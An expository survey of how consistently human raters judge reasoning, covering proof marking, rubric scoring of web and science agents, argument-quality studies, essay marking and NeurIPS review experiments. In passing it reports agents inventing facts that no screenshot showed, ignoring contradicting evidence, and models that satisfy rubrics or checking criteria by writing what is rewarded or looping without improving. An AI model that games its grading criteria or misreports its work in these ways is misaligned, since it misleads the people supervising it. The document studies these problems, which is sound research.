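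The researchers report a kappa of 0.76 for these marks, but it is a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so experts who often differ by a single point can still score well. This level of agreement is probably good enough for ranking models over many problems. It may not be for a rule that rewards only perfect proofs, because the difference between 6 and 7 then decides whether a proof is rewarded. Planted errors may also be easier to mark than natural ones, because the researchers designed each to match a deduction in the marking scheme.

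Even a good marking scheme leaves scores in the middle of the scale uncertain. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts marked more than 40% of the solutions and discussed every gap of more than one point. Small differences still arose over partial credit, which the researchers attributed to ambiguity in the proofs and subjective judgment. Discussion removes such differences from the final data, but a company that pays only one rater per solution can't use it.

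### Research mathematics

Contest problems at least come with known solutions and a shared idea of what counts as a complete answer. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians for problems from their own research fields, 77 so far, and had each problem's author mark the models' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). Other mathematicians then marked the answers to 18 of the problems again as a check, giving 144 pairs of marks.

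The two marks were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40. The graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each proof, and their agreement varied a great deal from one question to another:

| Question about the proof | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Did the model understand the problem? | 81.5% |
| Does it cite facts that do not exist? | 74.4% |
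| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Is the logic incorrect? | 66.7% |

Mathematicians agreed 93.7% of the time about the conclusion but only 66.7% of the time about whether the logic was faulty. The second figure is weaker than it looks because some agreement happens by chance. If both graders found faulty logic in half of the proofs, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.33, and if they found it in a fifth of them, to a kappa of about zero. The sample covers only 18 problems, and these figures exclude every pair in which a grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable". Still, the gap is large, and it matters for process supervision, which requires raters to judge the reasoning.

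Schmitt and colleagues traced conflicting marks to a cause that rarely arises in school mathematics. A model would cite a published theorem, and the second person to grade the proof would mark it wrong, not knowing that the theorem existed and applied. The researchers expect fewer such mistakes from the people who wrote the problems. Being a mathematician is therefore not enough to qualify someone as a rater at this level, and the right person may be one of a few specialists in the subfield.

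### Does agreement fall as problems get harder?

The *ProcessBench* figures say yes, and they are the best evidence on the point, because one group of researchers applied one procedure to four levels of difficulty. Set side by side, the other studies show no such trend:

| Source | Material | Verdict | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school problems, training solutions | First wrong step | 92% | 0.915 |
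| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school problems, right answers only | Sound or not | 87% | 0.34 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Competition proofs | Correct or not | 90.4% | about 0.80 (derived) |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Olympiad proofs with planted errors | 0 to 7 | 58% | 0.76 (weighted) |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Research-level proofs | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 0.40 |

DeepMind's raters agreed best of all when finding the first wrong step in children's arithmetic problems. But in judging whether a whole solution was sound, former olympiad contestants agreed better about competition proofs than DeepMind's raters did about those problems. The contestants were more expert, and faulty proofs were common enough for kappa to reflect agreement about them. Agreement also depends on the scoring scale. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers used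 the same detailed rubric to score 171 college quiz answers and gave the same score only about 45% of the time. The experts who marked olympiad proofs gave the same score more often, although the mathematics was much harder.

Difficulty lowers agreement when the raters and the question they are asked stay the same, but changing either can easily have a larger effect.

### Missed errors, standards of rigour and step boundaries

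Raters can disagree because one overlooked an error, because they demand different amounts of justification, or because they cannot tell which step an error belongs to. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to know which is most common.

Judges marking competition proofs for the Open Proof Corpus disagreed mostly because one of them had missed a mistake. The coordinator reviewed disagreements as they came in and rewrote any unclear instructions, but most cases didn't require this. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions, similarly concludes that the grader might catch nuances the experts overlook, though it recommends the grader only as a supplement to human marking.

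If raters disagree mainly because some of them miss errors, a majority vote is a poor way to settle disputes, since two raters who missed a flaw outvote the one who noticed it. Published error rates may then also be too low. For the first model in DeepMind's table, when one rater flagged a solution, the other had flagged it too in 7.9 / 19.8 = 40% of cases. If every flag was justified and the raters missed errors independently, each rater caught about 40% of the faulty solutions, and the true trace error was 19.8% / 0.40, or about 50%.

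That figure is an illustration, not a reliable estimate, because some flags were mistaken, such as the one on a blank line. If only the errors that both raters flagged were real, the rate would be 7.9%. The true rate is somewhere between the two figures, and the raters' verdicts alone are not enough to narrow the range.

Standards of rigour are easier to set, though doing so involves a trade-off. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Their instructions were meant to prevent disagreements. If a model invoked a theorem, annotators had to check that all its conditions held, and if it claimed that a second case "follows by a similar argument", they had to confirm that it did. As in DeepMind's labels, a step that builds on an earlier mistake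 counts as incorrect even if its own working is faultless.

Each solution then went through three rounds of review. Solutions took an average of 90 minutes to label and another 63 to review, for a total of more than 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes a step. At that pace, a collection the size of PRM800K would take over 200,000 hours. Pandit and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers overturned a label, so we can't tell how much the strict rules and the extra hours increased agreement.

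Step boundaries also cause problems. The models that wrote the solutions in *ProcessBench* divided them very differently, some into fragments that made no sense alone and others into long paragraphs with several deductions each. *ProcessBench* used a language model to redraw the boundaries before any expert saw the solutions. The boundaries were not redrawn for DeepMind's raters, which is why a blank line was counted as a step.

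Omissions are harder to assign to a step, because a case that the model never considered does not appear in any of them. Under the convention in *Hard2Verify*, annotators mark the last step as incorrect if the proof as a whole leaves out a case. If an intermediate result leaves out a case, they mark the step that states that result. Without such a rule, two raters who notice the same gap can mark different steps. Step boundaries cannot be the main source of disagreement, though, because the judges of the Open Proof Corpus marked whole proofs and still gave opposite verdicts on almost one in ten.

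## Writing criteria for good reasoning outside mathematics

Mathematicians share rules for checking a step, but no such rules exist for booking a hotel, choosing an experiment or arguing a tax case. Somebody has to decide what raters should look for before they can judge the reasoning. The usual tool is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that raters score separately. Raters answer several narrow questions instead of "Was this well reasoned?", and the points for each add up to a grade.

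*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents rubrics for web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Most of the team works at Microsoft Research, and the company Browserbase managed the outside raters. A rater sees the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots it worked from. There is no answer key, because the right result depends on what a website offers that day and on what the user would accept.

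Each criterion carries a maximum number of points, and the process score is the share that the agent earns:

process score = points earned ÷ points available

The points earned and the points possible both include only the criteria that apply. One task was to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would not have applied and the same conduct would have scored 9/9. Rosset and colleagues count a score of 0.8 or more as a success.

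### Separate grades for conduct and result

The agent also receives a yes-or-no outcome grade for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login wall fails on outcome but keeps its full process score. It loses process points only for mistakes it could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one attempt.

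"Process" has a looser meaning here than in mathematics. Many of the criteria test whether the agent found or reported something, which is a partial result, and few test whether it had good grounds for its next move. A high process score therefore shows that the agent handled the parts of the task competently, but is weaker evidence that it reasoned well.

Grading the outcome also takes judgment. If a user asks where a conference is being held, an answer that omits its second venue may or may not be good enough. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 agent runs that annotators for another benchmark had marked as successful, and the expert rejected eight under Microsoft's guidelines. In one rejected run, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose a phone screenshot.

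### Invented criteria and repeated penalties

Rosset and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics, and its early versions often included requirements that the user had never stated. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on the website Eventbrite and then find songs by any of its performers on Spotify. Here are the old and the improved rubric for the same attempt:

| Criterion | Old rubric | Improved rubric |
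|---|---|---|
| Event details | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket information | 0/1 | – |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | – |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for an artist on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Choice of songs | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to Spotify | 0/1 | – |
| **Total** | **5/9 = 0.56** | **5/6 = 0.83** |

The agent earned five points under both rubrics. It failed under the old one because it left out ticket prices and links that nobody had asked for. Invented criteria can also raise an agent's score. If the agent had included all three extras, it would have scored 8/9 under the old rubric, more than under the improved one.

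A second example shows that fixing a rubric can take more than removing bad criteria. The task was to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop. The response scored 2 out of 8 under the old rubric and 9 out of 9 under the improved one. Removing the two invented criteria, worth four points, would have raised the old score only to 2 out of 4. The rest of the gain came from the choice of hotel, which earned no points under the old rubric and full marks under the new one.

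Rubrics can also penalize one error several times. An agent had to list the members of NSYNC and Backstreet Boys and report the net worth of the one with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, which has ten letters, over Kirkpatrick, which has eleven. A poorly designed rubric would fail it for the choice and again for reporting the wrong person's net worth. Rosset and colleagues instead grade each criterion based on what the agent believed at that point, so the agent lost points for miscounting but kept those for looking up Timberlake's net worth.

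The rubric can give credit for steps that follow a mistake, whereas DeepMind's rule for mathematics counts every step after the first mistake as wrong. The rubric records how many parts of the task the agent handled well, and it can be lenient because a wrong answer still fails the separate outcome grade.

The researchers also found that when one call to a language model both wrote the rubric and scored the agent's attempt, the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. They now write each rubric from the task alone, before the attempt is read. The same precaution makes sense for human raters.

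### How far raters agreed about web agents

To measure agreement, Rosset and colleagues collected attempts at 106 tasks by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Raters first practised on ten attempts with gold labels. About two raters then judged each attempt, using the task and the unscored rubric. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on outcome and process, and a rubric score. Afterwards they saw an automated grader's verdicts and reasons and could revise their judgments. The table covers the 103 tasks with exactly two raters.

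| Verdict | Agreement before | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| Process, rubric score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 | – | – |

Before seeing the automated assessment, raters agreed more often about whether the agent had succeeded than about whether it had worked well. The difference was only seven tasks out of 103, which is modest evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the research mathematicians' marks, which matched much more often on the result than on the logic.

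Adding up rubric points produced the lowest agreement, partly because the cut-off turns scores as close as 0.78 and 0.82 into opposite verdicts. The two raters' scores differed by 0.21 on average, enough to put many attempts on different sides of the cut-off. Still, the scores had a correlation of 0.62, so the raters often favored the same attempts.

After raters saw the automated assessment, their raw agreement on outcomes rose but kappa fell. They changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. The published figures imply that the share of success verdicts fell from about 39% to 25%, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%. Kappa fell because raw agreement rose less than this shift alone would have produced.

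Seeing a detailed list of the agent's mistakes made individual raters stricter but barely reduced their disagreement about process verdicts. They changed 25 of these verdicts, yet still disagreed on 28 of the 106 tasks, compared with 29 before. (Among the 103 tasks in the table, the number was 28 both times.) If raters had disagreed only because one of them missed an error, pointing it out should have settled more cases. Some of the disagreement was probably about how much a known error should count against an agent.

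One rater described trusting attempts that looked orderly. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters for age, distance and certification and sorted the results by price, so the rater gave it credit. The automated grader flagged a cheaper car visible in the results. The rater concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". In another task, an agent listed the services offered at several UPS parcel points. They sounded like normal UPS services, and the rater noticed only after rechecking the screenshots that none of them appeared there.

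These are one person's recollections, but they describe the error that most undermines process supervision. The rater had a rubric, practice and the full record, and still gave credit because the work looked methodical.

The raters' verdicts after this stage are also no longer independent of the automated grader. Rosset and colleagues report that the grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but for outcomes this is true only of the revised verdicts. Against the raters' first verdicts, the grader's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the raters themselves. The revisions may well have been corrections, since the rater quoted above went back to the evidence. But some raters could also have abandoned a sound judgment because an explanation sounded confident, and the study had no further experts to check the revisions.

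### Alternative routes to a good answer

A rubric can also list the steps that a good solution should contain. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote such a list for each of 150 mathematical problems. Each list, called a minimal reasoning skeleton, has two to ten assertions that they consider necessary. This method has a difficulty that is more serious in subjects where there are many ways to argue well.

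A language model compares each step of a solution with the skeleton, accepts paraphrases, and marks the step valid or invalid. The base score is ten times the share of valid steps. The researchers then subtract one penalty for an early first error and another for length. The length penalty grows with

r = |N − L| ÷ L,

where N is the number of steps in the solution and L the number in the reference. It is half as large again if the solution is shorter than the reference.

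The baker who sells 15 of 48 rolls and packs the rest in threes illustrates the problem. A skeleton might require three assertions: 48 rolls baked, 33 left, 11 bags filled. Another solver could write four steps: the baker has 48 rolls, these would fill 16 bags, the 15 sold would have filled 5, and 16 − 5 = 11. Every step is correct, but none gives the 33 rolls left, and a strict judge can't match two of the steps to the skeleton. The solution also has four steps instead of three, so r is 1/3. A solver who writes 6 × 8 − 15 = 33 and then 33 ÷ 3 = 11 gets the same r with only two steps, and is penalized at the higher rate for being brief.

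Zheng and colleagues found that the best model scored 5.8 out of 10 on final answers. A combined score that gave the steps 70% of the weight averaged 4.36, with a high of 5.14. They conclude that scoring only the answers overestimates how robust the reasoning is. That may be true, but some of the gap could come from sound solutions that lost marks for taking an unexpected route or number of lines.

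*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for other routes. Its rubrics for mathematical problems have three kinds of criterion: standard good practice, known errors, and bonuses for extras such as an alternative solution or a cross-check. Each kind has a fixed total, 0.8 for standard practice, −1.0 for errors and 1.0 for bonuses, divided equally among its criteria. In a rubric with four standard criteria, two known errors and one bonus, each standard criterion adds 0.2, each error subtracts 0.5, and the bonus adds 1.0. If the bonus is for a cross-check, that one step earns more than all the standard practice together. The people who choose these weights therefore decide what counts as better reasoning.

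Criteria can also define a good step without referring to a particular solution. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted OpenAI's three labels to fourteen subjects, including law, history and philosophy. A step is good if it is correct, verifiable and well aligned with the problem, bad if it is incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant, and OK if it falls in between. These definitions don't favour a particular route to the answer, but they leave the difficult judgements to whoever applies them. For example, a legal answer may depend on whether a delay was "reasonable", and two lawyers can disagree about whether such a claim is verifiable, let alone correct.

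Zeng and colleagues gave a language model the definitions and the correct answers, then had it judge solutions to multiple-choice questions. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was free of errors and 70% of its verdicts that one was faulty. Without the definitions and the answers, their agreement with the error-free verdicts fell to 7%. Because they removed both together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The results provide little evidence that the method would work on questions without an answer key.

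### Faults that are visible without an answer

Some reasoning defects are visible in the trace, the record of what an agent wrote and did. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents doing scientific tasks such as identifying chemicals and running simulations. They labelled the parts of each trace as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgment, a commitment and so on, and recorded the links between them. They could then define faults by their structure. An untested claim is a hypothesis with no test attached, and a contradiction without repair is a hypothesis that evidence contradicts but the agent never revises.

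In one trace, an agent had to identify a compound from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its favourite candidate, an isopropyl ester, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the ester as its answer. A careful reader can object to this reasoning without knowing what the compound was.

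Other structural faults are harder to interpret, even when the criterion is precise. Ríos-García and colleagues report that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of traces. The rate was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of their three models from 2024 and 2025 on most tasks, and 35% for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. An agent that runs more tests has more results to leave unused, and some of those results do not matter, so a high count does not always mean poor reasoning.

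A language model assigned the labels, and three experts reviewed them on 25 traces. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of their verdicts, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every verdict was "correct". Judging from the published percentages for one pair of experts, one rejected about 39 of some 540 labels and the other about 4. They disagreed on about 43, so they seem not to have rejected any of the same labels.

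Ríos-García and colleagues therefore prefer a statistic that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.853. This is just the percent agreement rescaled (2 × 0.926 − 1 = 0.852), and it can't show whether the experts object to the same things. Two other experts marked a larger set of 773 traces by hand for behaviours such as faulty reasoning and missing checks, but each trace had only one marker, so they provide no measure of agreement.

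### Agreement on averages and on single traces

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested narrower criteria on a narrower task. An agent has to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms drives a simulated chemical reaction. In each of up to five rounds, it chooses the starting concentrations for an experiment and learns how well each mechanism fits the results. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 traces, six from each of ten models, on two criteria:

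| Score | Predictive reasoning | Experiment design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No concrete prediction of how the candidates would differ | Does not test the feature the agent calls important |
| 1 | A vague prediction, such as "should increase rate" | Loosely related to that feature |
| 2 | A specific, observable difference between mechanisms | Directly tests that feature |

One agent proposed starving the reaction of its starting material, because one mechanism needed extra material and should stall, while two others should continue. An automated judge gave this proposal the top score on both criteria. Another agent added some of the finished product to see whether the reaction would "reset". This had little to do with the difference the agent had identified, and the judge scored it 1 on both.

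Kuroki and colleagues measured the experts' agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On predictive reasoning, the correlation was 0.65 for single traces but 0.94 for the models' average scores.

Averaging can produce a gap like this when many of the raters' slips are independent. Suppose the variation in a rater's scores has three sources: differences between models (M), real differences between one model's traces (T), and the rater's own slips (E). Two raters share the first two sources but not the third, so their correlation on single traces is

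(M + T) ÷ (M + T + E).

If each model's score is an average over n traces, T and E both shrink to 1/n of their size, while M stays the same:

(M + T/n) ÷ (M + T/n + E/n).

With M = 0.50, T = 0.15 and E = 0.35, the correlation is 0.65 for single traces and 0.90 for averages over six. These values are invented, but they come close to what the experts achieved. The raters judge individual traces no better in the second case, but averaging cancels most of their errors.

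Experiment design did not follow this pattern. The experts' correlation was 0.73 on single traces and 0.60 on model averages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.91 for the latter. With ten models, the lower figure could easily be due to chance. It could also arise if one expert consistently liked how a certain model wrote, since averaging doesn't remove a preference that recurs in every trace. Many proposals also scored near the top of the scale, so small differences could reorder the models.

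Agreement on averages matters for choosing the best of ten models, but agreement on single traces matters more for deciding whether one trace deserves a reward.

### The price of narrow criteria

Kuroki and colleagues also had nine models repeat the task with explicit instructions to go through the reasoning steps in the rubric. Automated judges gave all nine higher average scores for predictive reasoning. The share of mechanisms the models identified correctly changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the nine changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The models had learned to write what the rubric rewarded, but they weren't shown to have become better at choosing experiments.

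The experts ranked the ten models more consistently on predictive reasoning than on experiment design, but predictive reasoning was the weaker guide to accuracy. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.92 for experiment design. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. A real difference is still plausible, because anyone can see whether a trace contains a specific prediction, whereas judging whether an experiment is well chosen requires an idea of what it would reveal.

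Rewarding a rubric score directly makes the problem worse. When Xie and colleagues trained models with a single score for the whole response, 48.1% of attempts at a set of competition problems fell into loops of rewriting and rechecking. Checking one's work is a sensible criterion, but the model could satisfy it by checking repeatedly. The rate fell to 26.5% when they attached each criterion to a particular step and kept the rubric score separate from the reward for the right answer.

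Legal researchers face a related choice when they describe reasoning without grading it. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) break Italian tax-court decisions into issues, facts, legal references, reasoning and outcome. They kept the scheme coarse so that a language model could fill it in reliably, and they acknowledge that this loses detail. The judge's application of the law to the facts, where most of the reasoning happens, remains a free-text field of about a hundred words.

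The evidence that narrower criteria raise agreement is weaker than their popularity suggests. None of these studies compared human ratings of the same material with and without a rubric. In the web-agent study, raters agreed less when they added up points than when they gave a single verdict, and two reviewers using the same detailed rubric for college mathematics gave the same score less than half the time. Unlike a single grade, a rubric does at least show where raters disagree.

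Criteria seem most useful for specific defects, such as a claim that no screenshot supports or a contradiction that the agent noticed and then ignored. One rater can point to the evidence, and another can check it. It is harder to assign points for whether an experiment was worth running or an argument addressed the real issue. If a rubric omits these questions because raters disagree about them, it will reward reasoning that avoids recognisable mistakes, even when that reasoning isn't good.

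## What essay marking, peer review and argument research have found

Teachers and journal referees were grading reasoning long before companies paid raters to grade AI models' reasoning. Much of what teachers and referees grade has no answer key. Researchers have measured how well these graders agree and, in a few cases, what improves their agreement.

### Cogency and persuasiveness

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorted their criteria into three groups. Logical quality, or *cogency*, means that the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality, or *effectiveness*, means that the argument persuades its audience. Dialectical quality, or *reasonableness*, means that the argument helps to settle the issue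 in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections.

One of their examples is the argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and an execution violates that right. The logic seems sound, but a reader who is angry about a particular murder may reject the premise that even a murderer has this right. Process supervision needs raters who can score the logic of such an argument regardless of how much it moved them.

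Three experts scored 304 short texts from a debate website on 15 criteria, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The first column of the table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, but it handles several raters and counts small disagreements less than large ones. The other columns, from two later studies, compare the experts' scores with the average scores of ten crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks.

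| Criterion | Two experts | Crowd and experts, 15 criteria | Crowd and experts, 4 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The first column overstates the experts' overall agreement, because for each criterion it covers only the pair who agreed most. Even these pairs agreed no better about cogency than about effectiveness, although theorists usually consider persuasion more subjective than cogency.

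The experts also barely distinguished cogency from effectiveness in their scores, with an average correlation of 0.81 between the two scores given by the same expert. Alpha and correlation are different statistics, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an expert's effectiveness score predicted that expert's cogency score better than a colleague's cogency score did. The experts may have scored the two qualities similarly because cogent arguments ought to be more persuasive, or because they based both scores on one general impression. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

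*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) compared trained linguists with crowd workers on posts from debate, question-and-answer and review sites. For debate posts, the crowd's scores on different criteria correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.96. The linguists' scores correlated less strongly, so training or expertise seems to help people separate the criteria. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) found that a post's length alone correlated with its cogency score at 0.34 to 0.44, depending on the site.

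Some disagreements were about what the writer meant. One post defended censorship on the grounds that free speech might let people challenge "Our Leader's beliefs", and added that if everyone obeyed, the firing squads would be unnecessary. Two linguists each gave it 4 out of 5 for cogency, but for effectiveness the one who missed the irony gave it 1 and the one who saw it gave it 5. The linguists also disagreed about whether an argument on Batman versus Superman should score lower for its trivial topic or higher for treating that topic seriously.

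### Training, simpler criteria and more raters

In a trial before the main study, Wachsmuth and six colleagues scored 20 comments, and agreement (alpha) among the seven was at most 0.22. They then discussed the results and rewrote their guidelines, and in the main study alpha reached 0.51 between the two raters who agreed most. But the three who agreed most in the trial had already reached between 0.23 and 0.60, depending on the criterion, so much of the apparent gain may come from counting only the raters who agreed most.

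There is better evidence for simplifying the task. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues paid 102 crowd workers $0.10 per rating to apply all 15 criteria to the experts' 304 texts. They concluded that the crowd did almost as well as the experts, which is fair for many of the narrow criteria but overstates the crowd's performance on the three main ones. Ng and colleagues then cut the 15 scores to four, turned the narrower criteria into guiding questions, such as whether the justifications were believable, and added examples. On 200 of the same texts, the crowd's agreement with the experts about cogency rose from 0.27 to 0.46, though part of the rise may be due to a different pool of workers. The improvement also didn't extend to every kind of text. On new debate posts, alpha between the crowd and the linguists was only 0.14 for cogency.

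People without training may also be more lenient. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024), 108 students used simplified definitions to score the same debate texts the experts had scored, and they gave high marks more often than the experts did. In step labelling, such leniency produces false positives.

Raters can also disagree when the question is simple. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, collected 30,497 short arguments and asked ten people about each one whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech. The average kappa was 0.12, although the researchers had picked raters with good records on earlier tasks. When the same raters marked which side each argument supported, kappa was 0.83, so they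 had evidently read the arguments and disagreed about their merit.

Averaging helps even when agreement is this low. If single raters' scores have a correlation of r with one another, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation to expect between two averages over k raters each:

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single raters' verdicts correlate at 0.12, the combined verdicts of two sets of five raters should correlate at 0.41. Gretz and colleagues split their ten verdicts per argument into two sets of five and found a correlation of 0.42. The predicted correlation rises to 0.58 with ten raters per set, and reaching 0.80 would take about 30 per set.

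Averaging recovers what the raters have in common, which need not be logic. When experts rescored 100 of the arguments on ten criteria, including cogency, the crowd's favourites and least favourites differed most in their relevance to settling the debate and their effectiveness at persuading. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) questions whether disagreement between raters is noise, since people with different experiences and values will give conflicting answers about what makes a good argument. If it isn't noise, using thirty raters gives a more precise measure of a particular group's average opinion, but a different group could have a different average.

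### Marking essays

Essay markers can agree much better than this. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two annotators reached an alpha of 0.95 for both content and overall quality, 0.84 for structure and 0.77 for relevance. The annotators were building a research collection, so the figures show what is possible under careful conditions, not what examiners achieve when they have many scripts to mark.

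Three annotators also marked which statements in the essays supported or attacked which others. Their agreement on these links, measured by alpha, was 0.58, partly because they had already disagreed about where the statements began and ended. People could thus agree closely on an essay's grade but much less on how its argument fitted together, which a rater of reasoning steps has to judge.

Markers also agreed less when they graded the strength of the argument. Wachsmuth and colleagues report that markers of 1,000 student essays came within one point of each other on a seven-point scale in 67% of cases. Two markers scoring at random would do so 39% of the time, and more often if they favoured the middle of the scale.

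### Choosing the better of two essays

In *comparative judgement*, a judge says which of two scripts is better instead of marking each one, which removes the differences between severe and lenient markers. A computer then fits a scale to many such choices, usually with the formula used to train reward models on raters' preferences.

*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that two people agree about 85% of the time on which of two pieces of creative writing is better. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this is a kappa of 0.70. Christodoulou and Wheadon run a company that sells the method. The agreement rate depends heavily on how close the two pieces are in quality. Under the formula, two judges agree 79% of the time when one piece leads by 2 points, but only 53% when it leads by half a point.

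Organisations that use comparative judgement often publish a different figure, a reliability for the finished scale:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of estimation error).

This reliability can't be compared with kappa between two markers. Kappa measures how well one verdict agrees with another, whereas this reliability describes an average over many choices, so it rises with the number of comparisons even if the judges get no better. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the formula's scale. Two judges who see the same random pair will then agree about 64% of the time, for a kappa of 0.27, but the reliability of the scale will be roughly 0.65 after ten comparisons per script and about 0.90 after fifty.

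Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that a judge could be perfectly reproducible and still only be measuring essay length. They also review the cases where human and AI judges disagree most, and find that most of these disagreements happen because a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting.

### Two committees for one paper

Unlike the other fields, peer review has experiments in which two groups of specialists took the same work through the entire process. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, each normally with at least three reviewers and a chair. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 experiment, which they had run. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning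 Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The kappas below are calculated from their published counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 kappa is slightly inflated because the 580 papers in the fourth row include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, it is 0.31.

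The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Even when both committees were unanimous, they sometimes disagreed with each other, reaching opposite decisions on 24 papers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair preferred the other committee's. Some committees disagreed about how much a known limitation mattered. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

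Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores into three parts:

score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's severity + reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

The variances were 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for personal opinion. Severity accounts for only 9% of the total, and personal opinion makes up half of the rest. On these figures, two single reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.55 they observed between the two committees. But the 0.55 is for committee averages, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.75 for averages over three reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 between such averages implies only about 0.29 between single reviewers. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved towards each other, which would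 make their scores look more reliable than they were.

They also compared the scores with later citations, an imperfect measure of a paper's influence. The correlation was not significant among accepted papers (0.05) and was weak among rejected ones (0.22). Reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

### What carries over to paid raters

Having several raters per item would help with model reasoning, as it does with essays, provided they judge independently, because ten raters who confer may supply much less information than ten who don't. Gold labels and practice rounds are also worth keeping, although the argument studies suggest that simplifying the task can improve agreement as much as adding more discussion.

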